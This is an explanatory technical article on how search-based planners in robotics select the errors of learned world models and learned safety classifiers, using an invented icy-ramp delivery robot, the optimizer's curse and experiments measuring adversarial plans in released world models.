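# How planners exploit errors in the learned safety labels of world models

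## Planning with a learned world model and a learned safety label

A world model is a machine-learning model that encodes observations, such as camera images, and predicts what follows from a sequence of actions. Roboticists use world models so a robot can compare courses of action before it moves. A planner searches for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome by proposing many sequences and using the world model to predict where each would lead. If some outcomes are dangerous, a learned classifier also gives each predicted situation a safety label, safe or unsafe. The planner discards any sequence with a step labeled unsafe and chooses the best of the rest.

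Both the world model and the classifier are approximations fitted to data, so some dangerous plans pass the safety check. A false-safe error occurs when the system labels an unsafe state or plan as safe. These errors matter more under a planner than their overall rate suggests, because the search keeps any plan that passes the check and scores well.

The running example is an invented delivery robot that carries parcels across a yard. Its shortest route runs down a concrete ramp with no railing. The ramp ices over a few mornings a year, and if the robot brakes on the ice, it slides off the edge. The robot's training data contain thousands of dry crossings and a handful of icy ones.

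### From camera image to latent state

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a small world model, about 15 million parameters, that shows the parts plainly. An encoder turns an image $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, the vector in which the model represents the situation. A predictor takes that vector and an action $a_t$ and outputs the next vector:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

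The hat marks a prediction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and the encoder summarizes it in 192. Training uses only recorded images and actions, without rewards or safety labels. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the actual next image, plus a term that stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same vector, which would make prediction trivially easy. To look several steps ahead, the planner feeds each predicted latent back into the predictor, and errors build up.

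That loss gives no extra weight to facts that affect safety, such as a film of ice, which changes few pixels. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

### Why the safety label is learned

An engineer can write down a safety rule for collision avoidance by requiring the distance from robot to obstacle to stay above zero. Many hazards have no such formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A formula for "about to spill" would need the positions of sweets that the camera cannot see and a physical model of the soft bag, the gripper and the table. In a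 simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. It could touch, push and tilt the neighbouring blocks, so a rule against contact would have forbidden the right behaviour.

People can recognize a spill in a picture, though, so the researchers labelled images and fitted a classifier to the labels. Their data for the bag task came from 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 demonstrations without a spill and 150 with one. The classifier is a safety margin function $\ell(z)$, a learned score on latent states, read as safe above zero and unsafe below. Its training loss is

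$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe } o}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-\ell(\mathrm{enc}(o))\bigr)\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed } o}\max\bigl(0,\ \delta+\ell(\mathrm{enc}(o))\bigr)$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. A safe example adds nothing to the loss once its score exceeds $\delta$, and a failed example adds nothing once its score is below $-\delta$. The loss averages each group separately, so a few failures weigh as much in total as many safe images. That helps with imbalance, but it cannot supply kinds of failure that nobody recorded. The size of the score also means less than it may seem to. Beyond $\pm\delta$ the loss is flat, so a score twice as high need not mean a state twice as far from failure.

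Other groups use close variants. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, trained with the same kind of loss on a balanced set of images, which they rendered from simulated configurations and labelled with the simulator's rule. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, trained a network to output the probability of a violation and used 0.5 minus that probability as the margin. Each step of their world model covers several environment steps, so they labelled a model step unsafe if any violation occurred within it, including a brief one between two predicted latents.

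Nakamura and colleagues fitted the margin function to latents of real images, but a planner applies it to predicted latents, which drift away from real ones over a long rollout. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues trained on predicted latents. Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Risk-Triggered Search* because of this mismatch.

### The planning problem

With these parts in place, the planner looks for the $H$ actions that solve

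$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \hat R(\hat z_{0:H},\,a_{0:H-1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(\hat z_t) > 0 \ \text{ for } t = 1,\dots,H$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the encoding of the current image and the predictor supplies every later $\hat z_t$. The predicted return $\hat R$ can be a sum of predicted rewards. In LeWorldModel it is simply the negative squared distance between the last predicted latent and the latent of a goal image. The problem one would like to solve has true states in place of $\hat z_t$ and the true failure condition in place of $\ell$.

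In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) require a plan's predicted cumulative cost to stay below a threshold. If every unsafe step costs 1, the threshold is 1 and costs are not discounted, this is the same as ruling out every plan with a predicted unsafe step. They also point out that the standard constrained search treats its estimates of cost and return as if they were correct.

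The constraint is needed because a plan with a good predicted ending can still take an unsafe route. Deng and colleagues tested a search that scored only closeness to the goal, on a task where a two-jointed arm had to reach a target without crossing forbidden zones. The arm reached the target in 81.17% of runs, but did so without a violation in only 9.50%. Their own method, which adds a learned risk check on predicted latents, raised safe arrivals to 50.17%, though violations still occurred in 37.83% of runs.

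### One round of the cross-entropy method

Planners usually approach this problem with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which improves a random guess by repeated sampling. Maes and colleagues use CEM without a safety check. With the check added at the third step, one round goes as follows.

1. Sample 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which starts with mean zero and variance one. In LeWorldModel each sequence has five blocks of five actions, or 25 environment steps.
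2. Roll each sequence out through the predictor, starting from the latent of the current image.
3. Compute the predicted return of each sequence and its lowest safety margin along the way. Reject every sequence whose lowest margin is not above zero.
4. Keep the 30 best of those that remain, called the elites, and refit the Gaussian to them: their average becomes the new mean and their spread the new variance.

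The next round samples from the refitted Gaussian, so the candidates cluster near the previous elites. For the delivery robot, early rounds would include routes around the yard and down the ramp. If the ramp routes pass the check, they score best because they are shortest, and within a few rounds nearly every sample goes down the ramp.

A planner's search budget is the number of candidate plans and refinement rounds it uses. Maes and colleagues use 30 rounds of 300 candidates on a block-pushing task, which makes 9,000 rollouts per planning decision, and 10 rounds on their other tasks. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) also gives each of its four sampling planners 9,000 model evaluations per decision. Deng and colleagues use a much smaller budget of three rounds of 128 candidates with 8 elites, and run this search only when the default plan fails the risk check.

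When no candidate passes, the planner needs a fallback. Deng and colleagues use either a zero action or the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues rank the constraints by priority and keep the candidates that violate the blocking constraint least. They also show that standing still is a safe fallback only for a body that can stop in time. In their simulation, a body with momentum and too little braking distance went through the obstacle.

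After the search, the robot executes some or all of the chosen actions, takes a new image and plans again. Replanning corrects errors that the next image reveals in time, but it cannot help a robot that has already left the ramp.

### Other planners

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples action sequences, but its new mean is a weighted average of all of them, not just the elites. Each sequence $i$ with predicted cost $C_i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-C_i/\lambda)$, so a small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the few sequences with the lowest predicted cost. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026), MPPI reached the goal in 97% of episodes on a two-room navigation task with no hazards. The simplest way to include a safety label in MPPI is as a large added cost.

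Gradient planners do not need many samples. Because the predictor is a differentiable network, the planner can compute how the predicted cost changes with each action and repeatedly adjust the whole sequence to lower that cost. This takes little computing time. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) timed several planners on the same frozen encoder, at one software library's default settings, against a learned method that needs no search. A call to CEM took 104 to 130 times as long as that method, MPPI 29 to 34 times, and the gradient planner only 2.0 to 2.4 times. However, gradient planning can be less reliable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) found that it exploited the model's errors on a maze task without hazards, while CEM hardly did.

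Another option is to do the optimization during training. A policy, a network that maps a latent state directly to an action, is trained on rollouts inside the world model and then chooses actions without search. The robot may no longer query the world model, but Wang and colleagues note that the policy can retain biases from the imagined experience it was trained on. Nakamura and colleagues use this method to train their safety policy, which takes over from another controller when failure seems close.

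### Three sources of a false-safe error

Suppose a plan passes the check and the planner sends the delivery robot down the icy ramp. The mistake could be in any of three places.

The classifier may have misjudged a correctly predicted state. The world model correctly predicts that the robot will end up tilted with one wheel past the edge, but the labelled set contains few such images, so $\ell$ gives the latent a positive score.

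The error can also be in the learned dynamics. The model predicts that the robot rolls straight down the middle, as it does in nearly all of the training data. The classifier correctly labels that predicted state safe, but the real robot is somewhere else.

The error can also come from the encoder, if it gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent. For example, dark wet concrete and clear ice can look alike in a camera image. If the encoder maps both to the same vector, a plan that is safe on concrete but unsafe on ice gets the same prediction and the same label on both, so one of the labels is wrong. No predictor or classifier that works from that vector alone can distinguish the two cases, however much it is trained.

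In a small test on a two-dimensional navigation problem with five random seeds, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues separated classifier errors from dynamics errors. With exact margins but an 80% speed error in the planner's internal dynamics, the agent reached the goal and violated constraints in three of the five runs. With correct dynamics and noisy margins, it stayed safe but never reached the goal. The same happened with a margin function trained on only half the workspace. They conclude that margin errors produce excessive caution and dynamics errors produce violations.

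That conclusion probably does not carry over to the ramp. A plan must pass the safety check at every step, so random noise in the margins is more likely to get a good plan rejected than a bad one accepted. The half-trained margin function happened to be too cautious outside its data, but another could be too permissive. None of their scenarios included a classifier that consistently scores a particular hazard as safe, which is the error to worry about when a hazard is rare in the data.

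The best evidence on encoder errors comes from experiments on a physical robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). In the first task, the robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety component was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows temperature poorly, and with camera images alone the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, it lifted the pan every time. In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability under 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that did cause a spill, while a model with a touch sensor did so once. Neither task involved a search over plans, so the results show what information the latents lack,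 but not how often a planner would exploit that.

Ordinary accuracy can hide the gap. A simple classifier on the camera latents of the wax task was right 87.0% of the time, but the average of its accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases was 62.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The effect grows as the hazard gets rarer. If 6 of 2,000 recorded crossings end in a fall, a classifier that labels every crossing safe is right 99.7% of the time.

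The three sources of error can also overlap. In the rice task, the camera model's classifier recognized spills well once rice was on the plate, but the model failed to predict them because a full and an empty bottle look the same beforehand. This looks like a dynamics error, but it comes from the encoder's input. The right fix depends on the cause. More labelled images of falls would help the delivery robot's classifier, and more recorded icy crossings would help its dynamics. If the camera cannot distinguish ice from water, neither kind of data will tell the robot whether a ramp is icy, so it needs another sensor or has to treat every wet-looking ramp as icy.

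## Why a search over plans selects labelling errors

A classifier can be wrong about very few plans and still be wrong about the one the planner returns. The probability that the returned plan is truly unsafe, called the selected risk, can be hundreds of times the share of unsafe plans among those that pass the safety check.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner generates 1,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous. The classifier passes 95% of the safe plans and 2% of the dangerous ones. On average, 855 safe plans and 2 dangerous plans pass, so about 0.2% of the passing plans are dangerous. An engineer who inspected passing plans at random would rarely find a dangerous one.

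The planner does not pick at random. Suppose every dangerous plan has a higher predicted return than every safe one, as the icy ramp has over the longer way round the yard. The planner then returns a dangerous plan whenever at least one passes. If the classifier's errors on different plans are independent, it catches all 100 with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the selected risk is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

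With 10 dangerous candidates instead of 100, it is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The table gives the selected risk for other cases.

| Dangerous candidates | Classifier passes 2% of them | Passes 1% | Passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 10% |
| 900 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 59% |

The last row applies to a search with 9,000 rollouts if a tenth of them were dangerous. With 100 dangerous candidates, the classifier could pass only about one dangerous plan in 10,000 if the selected risk is to stay below 1%. Better accuracy on safe plans would not reduce this risk, because the formula does not include safe plans.

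### What happens when the assumptions fail

The example assumes that dangerous plans score higher. If predicted return were unrelated to danger, the planner would in effect pick at random from the passing plans, and the risk of selecting a dangerous plan would be 0.2%. In intermediate cases, the risk depends on how many dangerous plans outscore the best safe plan that passes. It is 2% with one such plan and 18% with ten. Dangerous plans often do score higher, because engineers tend to add a constraint where the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe.

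The example also gives every dangerous plan the same 2% chance of passing. If instead ten of the 100 each have a 20% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but the selected risk rises slightly, to 89%. If two plans always pass and the rest never do, the planner always returns one of those two.

The classifier's average error rate on recorded data may also understate its error rate on the plans a search produces. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) argues that any optimizer concentrates on model errors that are rare in the data. If the classifier passed 10% of dangerous candidates instead of 2%, a planner that considered 100 of them would almost certainly choose one.

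The least realistic assumption is that the classifier's errors are independent. A hundred routes down the same ramp lead to nearly the same predicted latents, so the classifier will tend to pass all of them or none. If they share a single error that occurs with probability 2%, the chance that at least one dangerous route passes is also 2%. If they form ten groups with independent errors, it is 18%. The 87% figure therefore applies only when the dangerous candidates differ enough that the classifier has many separate chances to fail.

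When plans share a labelling error, the 2% is instead the fraction of situations in which the error occurs. Every dangerous plan passes in those situations, so reducing the number of candidates would hardly help. For example, if the encoder gives clear ice the same latent as wet concrete, the robot will take the ramp whenever it is covered in clear ice.

Finally, the calculation assumes a fixed list of candidate plans, but real planners generate candidates as they search. The cross-entropy method samples new plans near the best-scoring ones from the previous round, so one dangerous plan that is mislabelled as safe and scores best can draw the whole search towards it. Gradient planners can move directly towards errors. *CriticJEPA* (2026) splits each gradient step into a part that improves the true outcome and a part that only makes the prediction more optimistic. In its maze task, which tested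 goal-reaching, further optimization nearly doubled the optimism.

### Errors in a continuous score

The same effect appears when the label comes from a safety margin. Let a plan's predicted margin be its true margin plus an error $\varepsilon_i$, where the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of $N$ such errors has a simple bound. For any $t>0$,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb E[\max_i \varepsilon_i]}\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\,t\max_i \varepsilon_i}\bigr]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\bigl[e^{\,t\varepsilon_i}\bigr]\;=\;N e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

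The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\ln N/t + t\sigma^2/2$ as an upper bound on the expected maximum. This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, so

$$\mathbb E\bigl[\max_i \varepsilon_i\bigr]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, from $3.0\sigma$ for 100 to $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. It also holds for correlated errors, since the derivation does not assume independence. It does assume that the errors are Gaussian, and if large errors are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the maximum error can grow faster.

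A dangerous plan passes when its error exceeds the amount by which its true margin falls below zero. A 2% pass rate corresponds to plans whose true margins are about $2.05\sigma$ below zero. The largest of 100 independent errors averages about $2.5\sigma$, so at least one of 100 such plans usually passes. The probability is 87%, as in the worked example.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same bound in *Search or Scoring?* to analyse planners that try to reach a goal in tasks without hazards. They write the predicted cost as the real cost plus an error, and note that an error shared by all candidate plans does not change which plan is chosen. Their $\sigma$ therefore measures only the part of the error that varies between plans. A shared error can still affect a safety check, because the check compares each plan with a fixed threshold. If every predicted safety margin is too high by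 the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but all the dangerous plans may pass.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. A decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, so its average over many repeated analyses would equal the true value. Even so, the chosen option's true value is lower than its estimate on average. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected shortfall is $0.85\sigma$ with three options, $1.03\sigma$ with four and $1.54\sigma$ with ten.

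The reason is that an unbiased estimate is right on average over all its possible errors, high and low, while an option is more likely to win when its error is high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\mu_i$ be the true values and $V_i$ the estimates, let $i^*$ be the chosen option and let $i'$ be the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_{i'}\;\ge\;V_{i'}-\mu_{i'}$$

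The first inequality holds because no true value exceeds $\mu_{i'}$, and the second because no estimate exceeds $V_{i^*}$. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates do not affect which option is truly best. The disappointment on the left-hand side therefore averages zero or more.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If three true values lie one $\sigma$ apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is $0.54\sigma$. The original article gave $0.22\sigma$ for this case, an error that Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* traced to a faulty simulation.

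Correlation between the errors also reduces the average disappointment. Take two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high 50% of the time and the average disappointment is zero.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value and choosing between options based on the result. This removes the optimizer's curse if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where they would come from. The prior is hard to set for a rare hazard because it would have to reflect how often the classifier fails on a kind of plan that the data barely contain. In statistics, Andrews (2019) developed confidence intervals that remain valid for a target chosen by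 optimization.

A planner with a safety check maximizes predicted return, not the safety margin. Errors in the margin therefore matter only by letting dangerous plans through the check or keeping safe ones out, whereas Smith and Winkler's decision maker maximizes the error-prone estimate directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias in the choice between policies, where picking the most aggressively optimized policy that still looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is too low.

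### Why plans end up at the boundary

Sometimes the plan with the highest predicted return passes the safety check anyway, and the constraint makes no difference. Otherwise the constraint binds, meaning the planner could get a higher return without it. If a permitted plan has predicted margin to spare at every step, the planner can usually raise its return with a small adjustment and still pass the check. A thorough search therefore ends with a plan whose predicted margin is close to zero at some step, unless the best permitted plan has margin to spare and no small adjustment improves it.

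At the classifier's safety boundary, even a small error can change whether a plan is correctly labelled. A plan with a predicted margin of zero is unsafe whenever the error is positive, meaning that the classifier has overestimated the margin. If errors are positive and negative equally often, about half of such plans are unsafe, however small the errors are. Selecting plans for high returns can raise that share, because plans with higher returns become available where the classifier places the boundary too far out.

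On a dry day the delivery robot can use the ramp, and the shortest line follows the open edge around the inside of a bend. A planner that minimizes distance will choose a line with almost no predicted clearance. An error of three centimetres puts a wheel over the edge on that line, but would do no harm on a line down the middle.

An obvious response is to make the planner keep a buffer between the robot and hazards. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested this on two simulated navigation tasks. A network used the latent state to predict the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner had to keep that predicted distance above the buffer. On the simpler task, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 57% without a buffer to 7% with a buffer of 0.5 m, but the return also fell, from 1.9 at 0.1 m to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On the more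 crowded task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with buffers of 0.1 and 0.2 m, but rose to 43% at 0.5 m. In 26% of steps with the largest buffer, the planner's refinement procedure settled on a plan that broke the safety constraint, which suggests that there was no acceptable plan nearby.

The improvement with small buffers fits the boundary argument, but labelling errors explain few of the violations that remained. With buffers of 0.1 m or more, 93–98% of violations followed a plan that the model had marked as unsafe. The planner carried out those plans because it had no fallback. Younger trained one model and ran 30 episodes per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

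### Planner overfitting

In supervised learning, a model with too much freedom fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that planning has a similar problem. They varied the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much a planner values later rewards. The effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.5 gives two.

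With $\gamma=0$ the planner simply takes the highest immediate reward, so normally only one policy can be optimal, whatever the learned dynamics are. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, almost every policy is optimal for some possible dynamics. A longer horizon thus gives the model's errors more policies to favour. If $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the discount factor that truly matters, the loss from planning with a smaller $\gamma$ in the learned model is at most

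$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}\;+\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of samples of each action in each state, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of the model's errors, which rises with $\gamma$. The number of policies enters as the square root of a logarithm, just as the number of candidates does in $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

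Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short trajectories. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning was on average well below that and rose with more data. In a tree search on a larger problem, an intermediate search depth likewise earned the most reward, and the best depth grew with the number of simulated trajectories.

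Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the result and tried two other ways to restrict the planner. The first made the planner assume that a fixed share of its actions would be random. An intermediate share worked best, and the best share fell as the model improved. The second limited the size of the policy network on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Larger networks kept doing better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they did worse in the real environment because optimization had exploited the model's errors, a problem known as model exploitation.

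They also found that the bound is a poor guide to choosing a horizon. For their random problems, following it would have meant using the shortest possible horizon with fewer than 50,000 samples and the full horizon with more than 900,000. In the experiments, intermediate horizons performed best with only a few dozen trajectories.

Both groups measured reward, not safety violations, and a shorter horizon can miss a violation. If the robot needs eight steps to stop and the plan covers only five, the predicted states may not include the fall. Longer horizons were safer in Younger's experiments, but each horizon had its own world model, which could explain the difference. Planning for some random actions may suit a safety check better than shortening the horizon. It keeps the full horizon and penalizes plans that work only if everything goes as predicted, such as a path along the edge of the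 ramp.

### How far the evidence isolates selection

Selection can turn rare errors into frequent failures, but these arguments do not establish how often it does so in practice. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 163 works, conclude that choosing plans by their predicted outcomes does expose a system to its model's errors, but that the studies cannot always trace a failure back to the world model. A collision could also come from a badly specified cost function, a late action or a planner that did not act on a correct warning, and many studies of real systems lack the intermediate records needed to identify the cause. Few of the surveyed works measured both a model's confidence on hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. Wang and colleagues propose testing whether planners actively select plans with high epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack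 of data.

Jia and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of selection, though in tasks without safety labels. For each of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they took 30 action sequences from demonstrations, executed all of them and used the model to choose among them. In 95% of tasks, at least one sequence succeeded. Ranking the sequences by their real outcomes picked a successful one in 80% of tasks. Ranking them by one model's predictions did so in 50%, little better than the 45% for a random choice. As the number of sequences to choose from grew, success rose from 47% to 63% on the tasks where the model ranked best and fell from 42% to 32% on those where it ranked worst. Having more sequences to choose from can therefore lower the success rate by itself, but only where the model ranks them badly. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it is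 weaker evidence than a planned test.

They also degraded the model while keeping the task and planner fixed. On a block-pushing task, they stored one model's predictor at lower numerical precision and counted the failures in which the planner had tried a plan that the model rated at least as good as a known solution. These made up 22% of failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. In most of the other failures at full precision, the search had missed a solution that the model would have rated higher, so more search might have helped. A second model changed in the same way, but only at 4 bits. This is good evidence that model errors can turn a planner that searches too little into one that picks the wrong plan.

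A similar test for safety labels would run every candidate plan in a simulator to find out which are dangerous. For different numbers of candidates, it would then compare the share of dangerous plans among all those that pass with the share among those the planner returns.

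## Plans that are safe only in the model's prediction

A planner can choose a dangerous plan even when the safety label is correct for the predicted state, because the robot may end up in a different state. A better classifier would not help, because the error is in the learned dynamics.

Most experiments on this kind of error have no safety label and measure whether a planner reaches a goal or earns a reward, so a failure is a missed goal rather than an accident. Their central concept is the adversarial plan, which the model predicts will succeed but which fails in reality. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

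### Early cases

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes a case close to a safety violation. The researchers trained a neural network on about 500,000 steps of a simulated chemical reactor running under an existing controller. A gradient planner then made 10,000 adjustments to a 30-hour plan for three valves to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. Its objective also included a pressure target of 2,850 kPa, a little below the 3,000 kPa at which the plant must shut down. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When it was run in the simulator, the outcome was far from the prediction and the pressure exceeded the shutdown limit. The error came only from the learned dynamics, because comparing a pressure with a limit needs no learned classifier.

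The researchers' remedy was to penalize unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network to remove artificial noise from short stretches of recorded measurements and valve settings. Such a network changes unfamiliar stretches much more than familiar ones, so they used the size of the change as the penalty. With it, the planner reached the production target in about ten hours, much faster than the engineers' controller. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method (CEM) from 10,955 to 12,967. A gradient planner failed completely on that task without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. The penalty also discouraged exploration. When the researchers used it throughout training, performance stopped improving after about ten episodes.

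*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) describes a more visible case. In one simulated task, the planner had to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The learned model correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup for ordinary action sequences, but during planning, the search found sequences for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup. In another task, the search found actions that the model predicted would make a humanoid float in midair.

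The researchers also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. A planner that used the simulator as its model rarely overestimated its reward. Planners with learned models often did, and on the humanoid they did at almost every step.

Prediction error on held-out data did not reliably reveal this problem. Training the models to predict longer sequences kept reducing the error, but the reward eventually fell on two tasks, including the ball-and-cup task. Averaging the predicted reward over several networks doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task for one type of model, but Lutter and colleagues concluded that such ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation.

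### A test that runs every intermediate plan

These cases show that exploitation happens, but not how often. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured its frequency in world models that other groups had released. The main experiments used LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a large pretrained encoder extracts from images. There were three tasks. In Wall and TwoRoom, an agent must get through a door between two rooms, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube to a target. The experiments used 148 start-goal pairs on Wall and 200 on each of the other tasks.

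The planner was CEM with its usual 30 rounds of 300 candidates and 30 elites. It returned the mean of its sampling distribution as its plan, a sequence of five blocks of five actions. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the simulator from the starting state and recorded whether it reached the goal. They also compared the plan's predicted cost with its true cost. The predicted cost, which the planner minimizes, is the distance between the predicted final latent and the goal. The true cost is the same distance computed from the image the simulator actually produces.

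On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 rounds, success fell to 28%. Success declined less on the other tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. Over the full search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

Tian and colleagues summarize this with the adversarial rate, which is how often the final plan fails on problems that the plan from at least one round solved. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those, an adversarial rate of 52%. The researchers then extended the test to 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including a third released world model, JEPA-WM, and another planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI). The tasks included PushT (pushing a block), Reacher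 (moving a two-jointed arm) and PointMaze (navigation).

| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWorldModel | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWorldModel | 17% | 25 of 151 |
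| Cube | CEM | LeWorldModel | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | CEM | LeWorldModel | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWorldModel | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWorldModel | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The researchers conclude that the seven planners with rates of 14% or more need repair and the other six do not. The exact cut-off means little, since it falls between two planners that each lost 15 problems. The differences between tasks are much larger. Agrawal and colleagues had found that CEM hardly exploited DINO-WM on PointMaze, and Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of zero there. But CEM lost half of its solved problems on Wall with the same type of world model, so its apparent robustness depended on the task.

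Luck can inflate the adversarial rate, because a plan gets 30 chances to land close enough to the goal, and a single lucky round counts as a solution that the planner later lost. Luck cannot explain the Wall result, though, because the median true cost also rose after round 11. The researchers also ran 50 candidates from a single round and compared their costs. At round 10, on average 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did. This fits the selection argument that, as the search narrows to similar plans, the real differences between them shrink and model error increasingly determines which one is chosen.

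### Why the predicted states look normal

Tian and colleagues tested whether adversarial plans can be detected by looking for something odd in their predicted states. On problems that CEM had solved in some round, they measured how well various scores separated later plans that failed from later plans that still worked. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random working one, so guessing gives 0.5.

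The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final latent to its nearest neighbour in the training data scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

These scores fail because the planner has already optimized what they measure. It chose a plan whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and the goal is an ordinary image. All but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is.

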